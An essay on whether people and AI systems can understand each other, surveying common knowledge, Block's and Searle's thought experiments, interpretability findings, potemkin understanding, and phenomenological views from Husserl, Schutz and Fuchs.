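# Mutual understanding between people and AI systems, and how it could be tested

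## What would it mean for a person and an AI system to understand each other?

Two parties have mutual understanding of something, such as a poem, a plan or someone's grief, when they understand it in compatible ways, each understands how the other sees it, and both can tell that this is so. Philosophers, psychologists and linguists developed their accounts of mutual understanding for pairs of people. Now that people also discuss such things with AI systems, researchers ask whether a person and a machine can understand each other in this way, and what evidence would show it.

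Understanding something means grasping how its parts fit together, and someone who has grasped this can handle new cases as well as familiar ones. The most important distinction is between understanding and accurate description, because someone can repeat a set of true statements about a poem without grasping the poem.

Suppose Ruth is reading "Prayer (I)", a sonnet by the seventeenth-century English poet and priest George Herbert. The poem has no main verb. It is a list of phrases for what prayer is (Dolven (2024), in *Something Understood*, counts about twenty-six), and it ends with "something understood". Ruth pastes the poem into a chatbot and asks about the ending. The chatbot replies that after so many attempts to define prayer, the reader at last understands it. Ruth has always taken the words to mean that God has understood the person who prays. Dolven considers both senses and suspects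 that Ruth's is the more important. When Ruth types in her reading, the chatbot restates it in new words and links it to an earlier phrase, "Gods breath in man returning to his birth". The link is apt, and Ruth wonders whether the chatbot has understood.

### Three conditions

She is wondering, in part, whether the chatbot understands the poem in a way compatible with her own understanding. Two understandings can be compatible without being identical. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), a paper on designing AI systems so that people can understand them, describes a materials scientist and a community representative who each understand a technology well enough for their own responsibilities, though neither could stand in for the other. Similarly, someone who prays and someone who studies sonnets can understand Herbert's poem in different but compatible ways, as long as neither has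 misunderstood it. When Herbert calls prayer an "Engine against th' Almightie", he means a siege engine, and a reader who pictured a locomotive would have misunderstood him. People have long disputed whether a machine can understand anything in this sense.

Ruth may also be wondering whether the chatbot understands *her*, including how she takes the poem and why the ending matters to her. The chatbot might understand the poem well and still treat Ruth as a student in need of exam notes. Similarly, two good readers who have never met can understand the poem in compatible ways without knowing anything about each other's view. For the understanding to be mutual, Ruth would also have to see what the chatbot bases its reading on, which she may not have thought about.

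Even if Ruth and the chatbot understand each other, she may come away convinced that it was only echoing her, and then she cannot build on that understanding. It is at least as likely that she will feel confident they understand each other when they don't. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that people and AI models working on puzzles together gradually converged on shared ways of referring to the pieces. Observers would ordinarily take such convergence between two people as a sign of growing mutual understanding, but the paper concludes that it remains unclear whether the people and models were really building it.

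These conditions have a precedent in family therapy. In the 1960s R. D. Laing, Herbert Phillipson and A. R. Lee proposed three levels of intersubjectivity, the relation through which subjects share a world, a meaning or an experience. In *Intersubjectivity*, Gillespie and Cornish (2010) explain the scheme with a couple, John and Mary. John's view of how much freedom children should have is a direct perspective. Mary's idea of John's view is a metaperspective, and John's idea of what Mary takes his view to be is a meta-metaperspective. A researcher can compare John's and Mary's direct perspectives to see whether they agree, and compare John's view with Mary's idea of it to see whether she understands him. Comparing Mary's idea of John's view with what he thinks her idea is shows whether he realises that she understands or misunderstands him. If John wants complete freedom for children and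 Mary supposes he finds them too free already, he can correct her once he notices her mistake.

The scheme also distinguishes being understood from feeling understood. Ruth is understood if the other party's idea of her view matches her view. She feels understood if her view matches what she believes the other party thinks it is. The second comparison involves only Ruth's own thoughts, so she could feel understood even if there were no other party.

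Laing and his colleagues turned the levels into a questionnaire, but it worked badly at the top level. There, people in effect had to say how their partner would think they had answered a question about whether the partner understood them. Gillespie and Cornish report that later researchers mostly left this level out or got unclear results from it. They argue that people use such perspectives all the time ("perhaps my manager thinks I disrespect her") but cannot report on them when asked. So even between two people, the ability to tell whether one is understood is hard to measure by asking.

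### Knowing the same thing and knowing it together

The requirement that both sides can tell they understand each other resembles a more precise idea in philosophy and game theory, common knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know she will be in town, but neither has any reason to think the other knows. If she had sent one message to both of them, it would have been common knowledge between them.

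What the joint message adds is common knowledge. A proposition *p* is common knowledge between A and B when:

- A knows *p*, and B knows *p*;
- A knows that B knows *p*, and B knows that A knows *p*;
- A knows that B knows that A knows *p*, and the same with the names exchanged;

and so on without end. The higher levels can look like a logician's fussiness, but they change what people are able to work out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the case of diners who have eaten barbecued ribs. Take just two of them, both with sauce on their faces. Each sees the other's face and not their own, so each already knows that at least one face is messy. The cook now announces exactly this, and says he will ring a bell again and again until anyone messy has wiped. At the first ring neither moves. At the second, both reach for a napkin. Each has reasoned: "If my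 face were clean, the other diner would have seen no sauce anywhere and would have wiped at the first ring." Without the announcement that reasoning never starts, because for all each diner knows, the other sees a clean face and has no idea that there is any sauce at the table. The cook told them nothing new about the sauce. He made a fact that each already knew into one they knew together.

Nobody holds infinitely many beliefs about a dinner companion. Some theorists stop at the third level. The philosopher David Lewis found a neater solution in 1969, and the psychologist Clark (1996) builds on it in *Common ground*, a chapter of *Using Language*. In Clark's example, he and his son stand on a beach looking at a conch shell. Each has the information that the scene exists, and the scene indicates to each that the other has this information too and that there is a shell between them. Each could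 infer the endless further levels from this if needed, so neither has to hold them all as separate beliefs.

Researchers who study conversation use the broader notion of common ground, which is what two partners know, believe or assume together, and take each other to share. It can include false beliefs, such as that Napoleon was Greek. Neither partner can inspect it directly. Each acts on a private belief about what they share, and these beliefs can differ without anyone noticing. Clark imagines that he takes an object on the beach for a snail shell and assumes his son does too, while his son assumes they both take it for a conch. The mistake comes out only when Clark later mentions the snail shell and his son asks, "What snail shell?"

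Ruth's position is open to the same mistake. The poem and the reading she typed in are both part of the conversation, so they are natural candidates for a shared basis. But a basis in Lewis's sense requires that each party has the information and can take the other to have it, and Ruth is partly trying to find out whether a chatbot takes anyone to have any information. Its smooth use of her phrases will not settle that question. *Private Etymology* (2026), a paper on symbols that a person and an AI system reuse over a long acquaintance, distinguishes a model's confident behaviour from evidence that an expression belongs to the pair's common ground.

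### Agreement is something else

Ruth and the chatbot began with different readings of Herbert's last words, which does not by itself prevent them from understanding each other. Two friends who have argued about the line for years may be able to state each other's case and predict each other's next objection, which is about as good as mutual understanding of a poem gets. Dolven, summarising an essay by the critic Emily Ogden, notes that readers can admire criticism they disagree with. In Ogden's view, a critic fails by not showing how a claim could fit into anyone's life. The two friends do, however, need to be arguing about the same poem.

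People just as often agree without understanding each other. Two people may both call the same sonnet moving, each for reasons that would baffle the other.

The distinction between agreement and understanding matters for research because agreement is much easier to count. *TUX* (2026) sets out to measure "tacit understanding" between people and AI systems. A person and an AI agent separately place things along a spectrum, and the index scores how similar their placements are. A high score means that the two judge alike, which may well make it easier for them to work together. But it doesn't show whether either knows how the other judges, since two strangers who had never communicated could get the same score. In conversation, a chatbot that adopts whatever interpretation a person proposes will always agree with them, so its agreement is weaker evidence that it has understood them.

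### What a language model is

The chatbot in the example is a language model, an AI system that developers train in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a vast quantity of writing, and each round of practice adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Anything it can later produce about Herbert without looking it up comes from these weights. In post-training, developers train the model further to converse as a helpful assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many different characters, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, Ruth is talking with something roughly like a character in a story that the model is generating, which raises the question of whether the understanding she wonders about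 would belong to the model or to the character.

During a conversation, the model works from its context window, the text it can draw on at one time. This includes the poem, Ruth's messages, the model's earlier replies, and often background material that the application adds. The window of Anthropic's current flagship Claude models holds up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to the company's tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. The application sends the whole window through the model again at every turn. When the window nears its limit, the application has the model summarise the conversation and continues from the summary, which may drop details.

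Much less remains after the conversation ends. The conversation does not itself change the model's weights. Google Research's October 2026 article *The sleep framework* describes models as "largely static" once in use, and proposes a "sleep" phase in which a model could absorb new facts. Many products do carry over written notes. The model records something in one conversation, and the application inserts the note at the start of the next. If Ruth comes back on Thursday, the chatbot may have a note saying that she hears the ending of "Prayer (I)" as God's understanding, but it may have nothing of the exchange in which she came to say so. A friend would have forgotten much of that exchange too, though it might have changed how the friend reads the poem.

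### Two doubts

Ruth's chatbot may only be describing Herbert's poem without understanding it. She has seen only the text it produced, and a system trained on enormous amounts of writing, including criticism of poetry, might produce an apt paragraph about a poem it does not grasp. Ruth could reply that the chatbot did more than recite, since it put her own reading into new words. Dolven gives that reply some support by proposing that understanding something means being able to keep translating it for a person who does not yet see it. But Dolven also notes that current AI is especially good at paraphrase, which raises the question of whether ChatGPT, "paraphrast extraordinaire", understands. Dolven leaves that question for another essay, adding that the answer would have to change by the month, and claims only that a human being who cannot keep translating probably does not understand.

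The other doubt is about Ruth, who may only be projecting human qualities onto the system. People readily do this with machines, and *What Do You Mean?* (2025), a study of how people and conversational AI work out meanings together, warns that the habit complicates their dealings with systems that simulate human behaviour. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) goes further, arguing that people credit AI with mental states it does not have, while AI systems build statistical models that predict what people will do. This states the sceptical position fairly, but it assumes that even a very good statistical model of Ruth would not amount to understanding her, which is one of the things in dispute.

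Either doubt can be right without the other. The chatbot may describe the poem without grasping it, and Ruth may know this and project nothing onto it. Or she may be projecting understanding onto a chatbot that does grasp the poem, in which case she is right by luck. Ruth can't tell which case she is in by rereading the reply, because she would see an apt answer about Herbert in every case.

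## Can an AI system understand something, or only describe it accurately?

People who agree on everything Ruth's chatbot can do may still disagree about whether it understands Herbert's poem, because they have different ideas of what understanding is. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary computer systems. Given a number of seconds, each outputs how far an object will fall in that time.

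The first system, LOOK-UP, holds a table of distances for particular times, such as one second and two seconds. The second, EQUATION, uses a formula from Newtonian physics:

d = 0.5 × g × t²

Here *d* is the distance in metres, *t* is the time in seconds, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. For a fall of three seconds, EQUATION gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 9, or 44.1 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, so a real ball might fall only 43 metres. If someone measured that fall and entered it in the table, LOOK-UP will give the correct distance, while EQUATION's answer will be slightly too high. In the example, LOOK-UP answers 83% of test questions correctly and EQUATION answers 76%.

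Two imaginary scientists disagree about whether LOOK-UP or EQUATION better understands falling objects. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP, on the view that doing well on the test is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode treats the score as indirect evidence and credits EQUATION with the deeper understanding because its formula captures how distance depends on time.

If we ask both systems about a fall of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, but LOOK-UP gives nothing because it has no entry for that time. A programmer could patch it to take the midpoint of the two nearest entries, about 31 metres, which is good enough for most purposes. But the patched table would be useless on the Moon, where *g* is about 1.6. With that value, EQUATION gives 7.2 metres for a three-second fall, an answer that averaging Earth measurements will not produce. The philosopher James Woodward, whom Chen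 and colleagues cite, ties understanding to the ability to answer such questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

The patch also shows that a new input distinguishes the two systems only if it differs enough from what LOOK-UP already holds. This is a serious problem for testing language models, which have trained on so much writing that it is hard to know what would be new to them.

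### What understanding might consist of

Chen and colleagues divide theories of understanding into two main kinds. On a model-based account, a system understands something if it has the right internal structure, such as a representation of how the parts of the thing depend on each other. EQUATION has such a structure and LOOK-UP doesn't, even where they give the same answers. On an ability-based account, understanding is a matter of what the system can do. This account also favours EQUATION if the relevant abilities include dealing with new cases. The everyday idea of grasping how things fit together is closer to the model-based account, and success on new cases is evidence of that grasp.

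Both accounts have awkward cases. If neuroscientists found that someone's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but the person constantly misapplied it, few people would say they understood the law. On the other hand, a system can do well on a test because its developers optimised it for that test, and then fail when the questions change slightly.

A theorist can add further requirements to either account. One is the right causal history, meaning that the structure or ability must come from the thing understood. LOOK-UP meets this requirement fairly well if its entries come from real measurements, though it is connected only to the falls that someone measured. In another example, an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex over many sessions. A second Alex, similar in every relevant way, would have left the system in the same state, but the system has never dealt with her.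 Anyone who feels that the therapist understands only the first Alex is treating causal history as a requirement. Another possible requirement is subjective experience, which seems more relevant to understanding grief than gravity.

### Block's machine and Searle's room

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a look-up table that stores a sensible reply to every conversation that could arise within, say, an hour. At each turn the machine finds the conversation so far in its table and outputs the reply stored beside it. A person could talk to it for the whole hour without noticing anything odd, yet all the intelligence in its replies would belong to the programmers who filled in the table. If that is right, understanding requires more than talking sensibly.

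The best reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these strings are gibberish, but there are still far more sensible hour-long conversations than any computer could store. So a real system that converses well about almost anything must use a method that needs less storage than looking up whole conversations. This limits what the example shows about actual chatbots, though it doesn't refute Block, who needs the machine to be possible only in principle.

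*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025), a book defending the view that systems like ChatGPT have minds, treats sensible conversation as evidence of understanding, without claiming that understanding consists in it. If Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife, he might be innocent, but the scene is still strong evidence of guilt. Cappelen and Dever argue that, in the same way, the mere possibility of Block's machine, which would converse sensibly by looking up stored replies, gives us no reason to doubt that ChatGPT understands our questions. They add that people are very good at telling what has a mind, and that hundreds of millions of them take ChatGPT to understand them.

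People learned to recognize understanding by dealing with other people and with animals, which may not prepare them to judge chatbots. A chatbot trained on human writing would tend to sound like someone who understands, whether or not it does. Nobody has an independent record of which chatbots understood, so people can't check their impressions against one.

John Searle's Chinese Room argument, from 1980, applies to more systems than Block's machine. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room and receiving notes in Chinese. He follows an English rulebook that tells him which characters to write in response, and the people outside think the answers come from a native speaker. Searle still doesn't understand a word. A computer running a program also just manipulates symbols according to rules, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Chen and colleagues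 compare the person in the room to LOOK-UP, but Searle's rules need not form a table. They could include every step of a language model's arithmetic, so pointing out that language models are not tables does not answer his argument.

The strongest answer, usually called the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the notes. The whole system might understand Chinese even though Searle doesn't, just as a woman can understand Chinese although none of her neurons does. Searle responded that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this assumes that any understanding the procedure produced would have to be his. If someone worked through another mind's processes by hand, there is no obvious reason why they would share its thoughts. The systems reply therefore shows only that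 Searle's ignorance leaves open whether the system understands Chinese.

### If nobody could tell the difference

Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, point out that nobody outside Searle's Chinese room would notice if a fluent Chinese speaker replaced him. Their pragmatic view of understanding draws on the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Richard Rorty. When we see someone running towards a bus stop, we suppose that she wants to catch the bus, which lets us predict that she may wave to the driver, even though we never observe her desire. On this view, we are likewise entitled to say that a chatbot understands if saying so helps us predict what it will do and deal with it.

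The view explains why people talk about chatbots as they do. But Van Dijk and colleagues accept that scientists may have reason not to ascribe understanding to a model, because scientists' theories must also fit with other theories, including those of the brain. Oddly, then, Ruth could be justified in saying that her chatbot understands the poem while a neuroscientist was justified in refusing to say so, and neither would be mistaken. Ruth may feel that this answer is about her rather than the chatbot she was asking about.

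Agüera y Arcas (2022) claims in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* that statistics "do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". He told LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle and it broke. When he asked what broke, LaMDA answered that it was the bottle. He then said that he had dropped a violin on the bowling ball, and LaMDA answered that the violin broke. Grammar alone cannot settle what "it" refers to in these sentences, and he reports that no web page described these particular accidents. He argues that we should give up the idea of fake understanding until someone can say how to distinguish it from real understanding.

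Durt replies in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* that such systems work only with "co-text", the text surrounding a word, and that meaning depends on a much wider context of life and action. A person can learn from a dictionary that a shehnai is something like an Indian oboe, but only because they already understand some of the words in the definition. Someone who knew every word only through its relations to other words would be like Searle in the Chinese room.

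Durt's point may not answer the demand for a test, since a system confined to co-text might still pass any conversational test. But a test could also examine how a system works inside. LOOK-UP and EQUATION can give identical answers throughout an exam, and anyone who opened them up could still tell them apart.

### Inside a language model

A language model is much harder to inspect than EQUATION, but researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability have begun to work out what computations these models perform. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that the findings are increasingly hard to reconcile with the idea that the models only match surface patterns of words.

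Their main example is a "feature", a pattern of internal activity that researchers found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It became active when the input named the Golden Gate Bridge, described it in another language or showed a picture of it. Other bridges activated it weakly at most. To find out whether the feature affected the model's output, the researchers held its activity at ten times the normal maximum. They then asked the model about its physical form, and it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

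Beckmann and Queloz call this ability to connect many descriptions of one thing conceptual understanding, the lowest of their three tiers. In the middle tier, a model links concepts into facts and keeps track of changes in the world, and in the highest it finds a principle that unifies many facts. They also describe "grokking", in which a model seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples and then abruptly begins to handle new ones. Its internal complexity typically falls at the same time, as if LOOK-UP had turned into EQUATION.

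Other researchers look for world models, which are internal representations that preserve the structure of some part of the world. Chen and colleagues describe two contrasting results. One team trained a language model on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and could then recover the state of the board from the model's internal activity. Another team studied a system trained on taxi routes. It predicted routes well enough that a passenger might never have noticed a problem, but the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets.

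Cappelen and Dever believe that language models have minds, but they doubt that this kind of research can show it. They imagine discovering that a group of neurons in the shape of Argentina lights up whenever someone thinks about Aristotle. The shape wouldn't show that the person was thinking about Argentina. Similarly, researchers choose the label "Golden Gate Bridge" for a feature, and something other than the label has to make the feature *about* the bridge.

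Beckmann and Queloz reasonably answer that the feature affects the model's behaviour, as the experiment showed, and that it emerged in training because it helped the model predict text. On some theories of representation, this kind of history gives an internal state the function of representing something, so the state can also be wrong. That seems enough to rule out a coincidence like the Argentina one. Still, recognising a bridge under many descriptions is a modest achievement compared with seeing how Herbert's phrases about prayer bear on his poem's last two words.

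Beckmann and Queloz also stress that a model's sophisticated mechanisms coexist with memorised passages and crude shortcuts. So even if Ruth knew that her chatbot could understand some poems, she wouldn't know whether its reply about this one came from that ability or from partly memorised criticism of a famous sonnet.

### Defining a rhyme and finding one

A mixture of this kind could make a model's grasp of a concept uneven in ways a person's would not be. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests for this. A teacher will normally assume that a student who can define a haiku can also recognise one. This works because people misunderstand haikus in predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will give the wrong definition and also misidentify poems.

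The paper makes the assumption precise by defining an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant statement or example as valid (1) or invalid (0), with *f\** as the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions *S* such that any human interpretation that agrees with *f\** on every question in *S* must be *f\**. A good exam for people contains keystones. But the guarantee covers only human interpretations, so a machine with some other interpretation could answer everything in *S* correctly and still get the concept wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which had impressive fronts and nothing behind them.

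They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then gave them tasks that involved using the concepts they had defined correctly:

| Task | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether something is an example of the concept | about 28% (guessing would give 50%) |
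| Producing an example that meets set conditions | 40% |
| Editing something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a verse with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

In another experiment, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then judged its own work in a separate query. GPT-4o's judgement conflicted with its earlier answer about 32% of the time. For o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, the figure was below 2%.

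For most of these models, then, defining a concept well was poor evidence of understanding it more broadly. They may still have had some grasp, since a table of definitions could not have produced any of the right answers. Some errors may have had narrower causes. Models take in text as tokens, which don't directly record how words sound, so a model might understand what a rhyme is and still be bad at finding one, as someone deaf from birth might be. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they support this with examples rather than a measured error rate for people. Much stronger models have since replaced all seven, so the percentages are out of date.

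The argument about keystones still applies to new models. A high score on an exam designed for people shows that a model understands only if its possible misunderstandings are like ours. This matters for the pragmatic view too. Anyone who heard GPT-4o define the rhyme scheme, decided that it understood the scheme and predicted that it could finish the verse would have been wrong. Attributing understanding to it would therefore have failed by the pragmatists' own standard.

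### Does the output mean anything?

Even a sceptic about machine understanding usually allows that the chatbot described Herbert's poem. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny this as well. They argue as follows:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced them had certain intentions.
2. Language models cannot have those intentions.
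3. So the outputs of language models have no meaning.

If they are right, the chatbot's remark about Herbert was neither true nor false, so it wasn't an accurate description of anything. Ruth supplied the meaning herself, as she might if an ant crawling across sand happened to leave a trail shaped like an English sentence.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so they naturally suppose she means that kind of bat. But what Sita said still seems false, because she meant the animal. Her intention need not be conscious, as long as her concept of the animal explains her choice of words.

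One objection is that words can get their reference from the community that uses them. In a case that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from the philosophers Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, her claim is false, because the proof was Gödel's, but it is still about Peano. The name refers to him because of how other people have used it. Language models also get their words from people who used them meaningfully, so perhaps their words refer in the same way.

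Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name also takes an intention. They follow the philosopher Saul Kripke, who pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. They add that a community's usage cannot determine which of the two kinds of bat is meant, because the community uses the word for both. But if someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot answers that bats can, the question seems to determine which kind the answer is about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that it determines only which meaning is most useful for the reader to assign. The first premise therefore depends on whether a conversation can fix what a word means or only help people guess what a speaker intended.

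The argument is weaker in its second premise, which depends on how language models work. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector (a list of numbers) whichever kind of bat is meant, but this is true only at the first step. Beckmann and Queloz explain that later layers adjust each word's representation to the words around it, so "bank" near "water" and "mud" gets a different representation from "bank" on its own. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also require little for an unconscious intention, which they describe as a connection between an internal representation and behaviour. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment found something very like this.

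Suppose a community spoke English\*, a language with the same sentences as English, in the same statistical patterns, but with wildly different meanings. A model trained on its writing would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so the weights alone cannot determine what the model's words mean. People who think that reference depends on history would agree, and add that a person's internal state alone doesn't determine what their words mean either. In Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, two people who are alike on the inside refer to different liquids when they say "water", because different liquids fill the lakes on their planets.

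Cappelen and Dever used to rely on a theory of this kind. In a 2021 book, they proposed that an AI system's term can refer to the main causal source of the information the system associates with that term. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If the main source of the information a model associates with the name is a famous boxer, then on this theory a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer.

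In their newer book, Cappelen and Dever no longer start from a theory of reference. They point out that we are much surer that people can talk about Paris than we are of any theory of how they do it. They think we should likewise accept that ChatGPT can tell us things about Paris, and require theories of reference to fit. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye dispute that ChatGPT tells us anything, and their account predicts that its output would *seem* meaningful to us whether or not it is.

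If the appeal to the community succeeds and the chatbot's word "prayer" does refer to prayer, then the chatbot can at least make true statements about prayer. But it may still have no understanding of the subject. Lucy's word, for example, refers to Peano even though her only belief about him is false.

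## Does mutual understanding need two subjects who share a world?

Even if Ruth's chatbot understands Herbert's poem, it may be the wrong kind of thing for her to share an understanding with. In *Understanding Sophia?*, Fuchs (2022), a psychiatrist and philosopher, distinguishes between understanding something and understanding someone. Understanding someone means taking what they say or do as an expression of their intentions, beliefs and feelings. Sophia, a humanoid robot, makes eye contact and has joked about the English weather on a talk show. Fuchs accepts that people can get information from Sophia, as they can from an instruction manual, but he thinks they cannot understand Sophia because there is nobody there to understand.

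Edmund Husserl, Alfred Schutz, Hans-Georg Gadamer and Donald Davidson all thought that people understand each other through a world they share, but they disagreed about what sharing a world involves. Their disagreement affects whether a chatbot's problem could be fixed. The problem might be that it isn't alive, which no upgrade would change, or only that it can't see what the person it's talking to is looking at.

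### A body like one's own

Husserl founded phenomenology, the study of experience as it appears to the person who has it. In the fifth of his *Cartesian Meditations* (1931), he asks how anyone can experience another person as a subject. Ruth never has anyone else's experiences. When a friend sits down opposite her, strictly speaking, only a body appears to her, yet she sees a friend.

Husserl's answer starts from Ruth's own body, which she can look at like any other object but also feels from within and moves at will. When she sees another body that looks and moves like hers, she pairs it with her own and, without inferring it, sees the other as a living body too. A child who has learned what scissors are for sees the next pair as scissors at first glance, and Husserl thinks we see people as people in much the same way.

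Husserl compares this with seeing the front of a house and taking it to have a back. Ruth could walk round the house, but she could never have the friend's experiences directly. If she did, they would be her own, and the friend would not be someone else. The best confirmation she can get is that the friend's behaviour stays coherent. The friend also sees the table from the other side, and Ruth takes that view to be the one she would have from the friend's chair. So the table becomes one thing that they both see. Husserl thinks this is how anyone comes to have an objective world.

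A chatbot that only produces text gives Ruth no body to pair with her own. A letter doesn't either, but she can suppose that somebody wrote it. She would probably see a convincing android as another subject, because it would look like her and behave coherently. She might be wrong, and Husserl's account doesn't settle whether a particular machine is a subject, because it explains how others appear to us.

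Fuchs agrees that people respond to lifelike machines in this way. Even a robotic lawnmower that can't find its charging station can arouse sympathy. But he thinks the sympathy is misplaced, because a real robot like Sophia has no feelings. Readers' sympathy for Anna Karenina is different, because she would have feelings if she existed.

Fuchs's argument that no robot could have feelings starts from what people share with each other and with other animals. They are born, grow, need air, food and warmth, and die. He calls this shared condition "conviviality". He thinks we take it for granted that someone is conscious because they live as we do, rather than working it out from their behaviour. On his account, feeling comes from the work of staying alive. An animal's body has to stay within narrow limits, and the animal feels departures from them as hunger, thirst or pain. A robot may need recharging,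 but it doesn't maintain itself by turning food into its own parts, so on this view nothing can matter to it.

If this is right, it rules out mutual understanding with any machine, however well it senses, remembers or performs. Fuchs wrote that AI systems failed at questions such as where Peter's nose is when Peter is in New York. Language models now answer such questions easily, but his objection doesn't depend on those failures, because he had already granted for the sake of argument that machines might one day converse perfectly.

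The argument's weak point is that it infers what feeling requires anywhere from how it works in animals, the only things we are confident have feelings. This does not show that keeping oneself alive is necessary for feeling. Nor is it sufficient, since bacteria also keep themselves alive and few people think they feel anything. The philosopher Anna Strasser raises a related objection in *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?* (2024), arguing that the biological view does not explain why feeling and meaning could arise only from the electrochemistry of brains and not in silicon. Fuchs can answer that metabolism makes the difference, but he still has to explain why metabolism should produce experience when other kinds of self-regulation don't.

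Fuchs also thinks that understanding words involves feeling. When a friend asks him for a hammer, he recognises the request and experiences this as a feeling of "I understood". Handing over the hammer is only a consequence. But people often have that feeling when they have misunderstood, so understanding can't consist in it. Fuchs is more persuasive about what makes understanding mutual. When two people talk, each is aware of being addressed by the other. A chatbot can produce the word "you" without being aware of anyone, so Ruth can't tell from the word whether it is aware of her.

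### Living through the same time

In a 1953 essay, Schutz, a sociologist and philosopher who drew on Husserl, described two assumptions that people take for granted in ordinary dealings, which he called the "reciprocity of perspectives". People assume that if they changed places, each would see things as the other does now. They also assume that the differences between their life histories don't matter for the purpose at hand. If Ruth points out a line to a friend across the table, she assumes that the friend could see it from Ruth's chair, and that the friend's upbringing doesn't affect finding it. The second assumption is less safe when they discuss what the line means, because someone who grew up praying may understand it differently.

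Ruth can't easily make the first assumption about a chatbot, since she has no idea what changing places with it would be like. The second is easier to check. If the chatbot treats Herbert's rhyme scheme as important when she cares about the prayer, she can say so and see whether its replies change. Both of Schutz's assumptions are working assumptions, which people hold until something goes wrong, and neither requires a partner with a living body.

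His earlier essay "Making Music Together" (1951) sets a stricter condition. Musicians understand each other without putting the music into concepts, so Schutz thinks something more basic than language must make communication possible. He calls it a "mutual tuning-in relationship", in which two people experience themselves as a "we" by living through the same stretch of time. Someone can know Pythagoras's theorem without repeating the proof, but can grasp a string quartet only by following it as it unfolds. Schutz says the same of poetry. A sentence or two can tell the story of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, but to grasp it as a poem one must read it from beginning to end.

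According to Schutz, a pianist playing a sonata by a long-dead composer shares something of the composer's inner time. The members of a quartet also share outer time. Each watches the others' faces and hands, and adjusts to what they are about to do.

Current language models meet these conditions poorly. A model processes the words of a prompt largely in parallel, keeping track of their order, and produces only its reply piece by piece. It doesn't go through Herbert's sonnet at anything like a reader's pace. But engineers could build a different kind of system, such as a robot cellist that slows down when the violinist does, and it would share outer time with the other players. Schutz would still ask whether it had inner time, by which he means a stream of consciousness. So his objection, like Fuchs's, depends on whether machines can have experiences.

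The case of the dead composer shows that Schutz allows for one-sided sharing, since the composer never tunes in to the pianist. Ruth could therefore live through Herbert's poem with Herbert, in Schutz's sense, and use the chatbot for background, as she would a programme note.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello found something like Schutz's "we" in infants. Towards the end of their first year, babies begin to engage in joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and both know it. In an experiment that Tomasello and colleagues published in 2004, one-year-olds pointed at an interesting event. If an adult looked back and forth between the event and the child and showed interest, the children seemed satisfied. If the adult looked only at the event, or only at the child, the children tended to point again. Getting the adult to look was not enough, so they apparently wanted to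 share their interest. Tomasello thinks that this motive, together with the ability to form joint goals ("shared intentionality"), sets humans apart from other great apes and makes language possible. An AI system with a camera can identify what someone is pointing at. The one-year-olds seemed to want more than that, but an experimenter could programme a robot to look back and forth as the adult did, and the children might well be satisfied.

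Adults also do things together with infants and small children who can't yet form complex plans or make promises, which makes it hard to argue that social life requires fully capable partners. Strasser argues that partners in a joint action need not have equal abilities, and that people's dealings with language models may similarly be "quasi-social". She places chatbots between tools and full partners. In the most minimal case, only the human has any sense of commitment to the joint activity.

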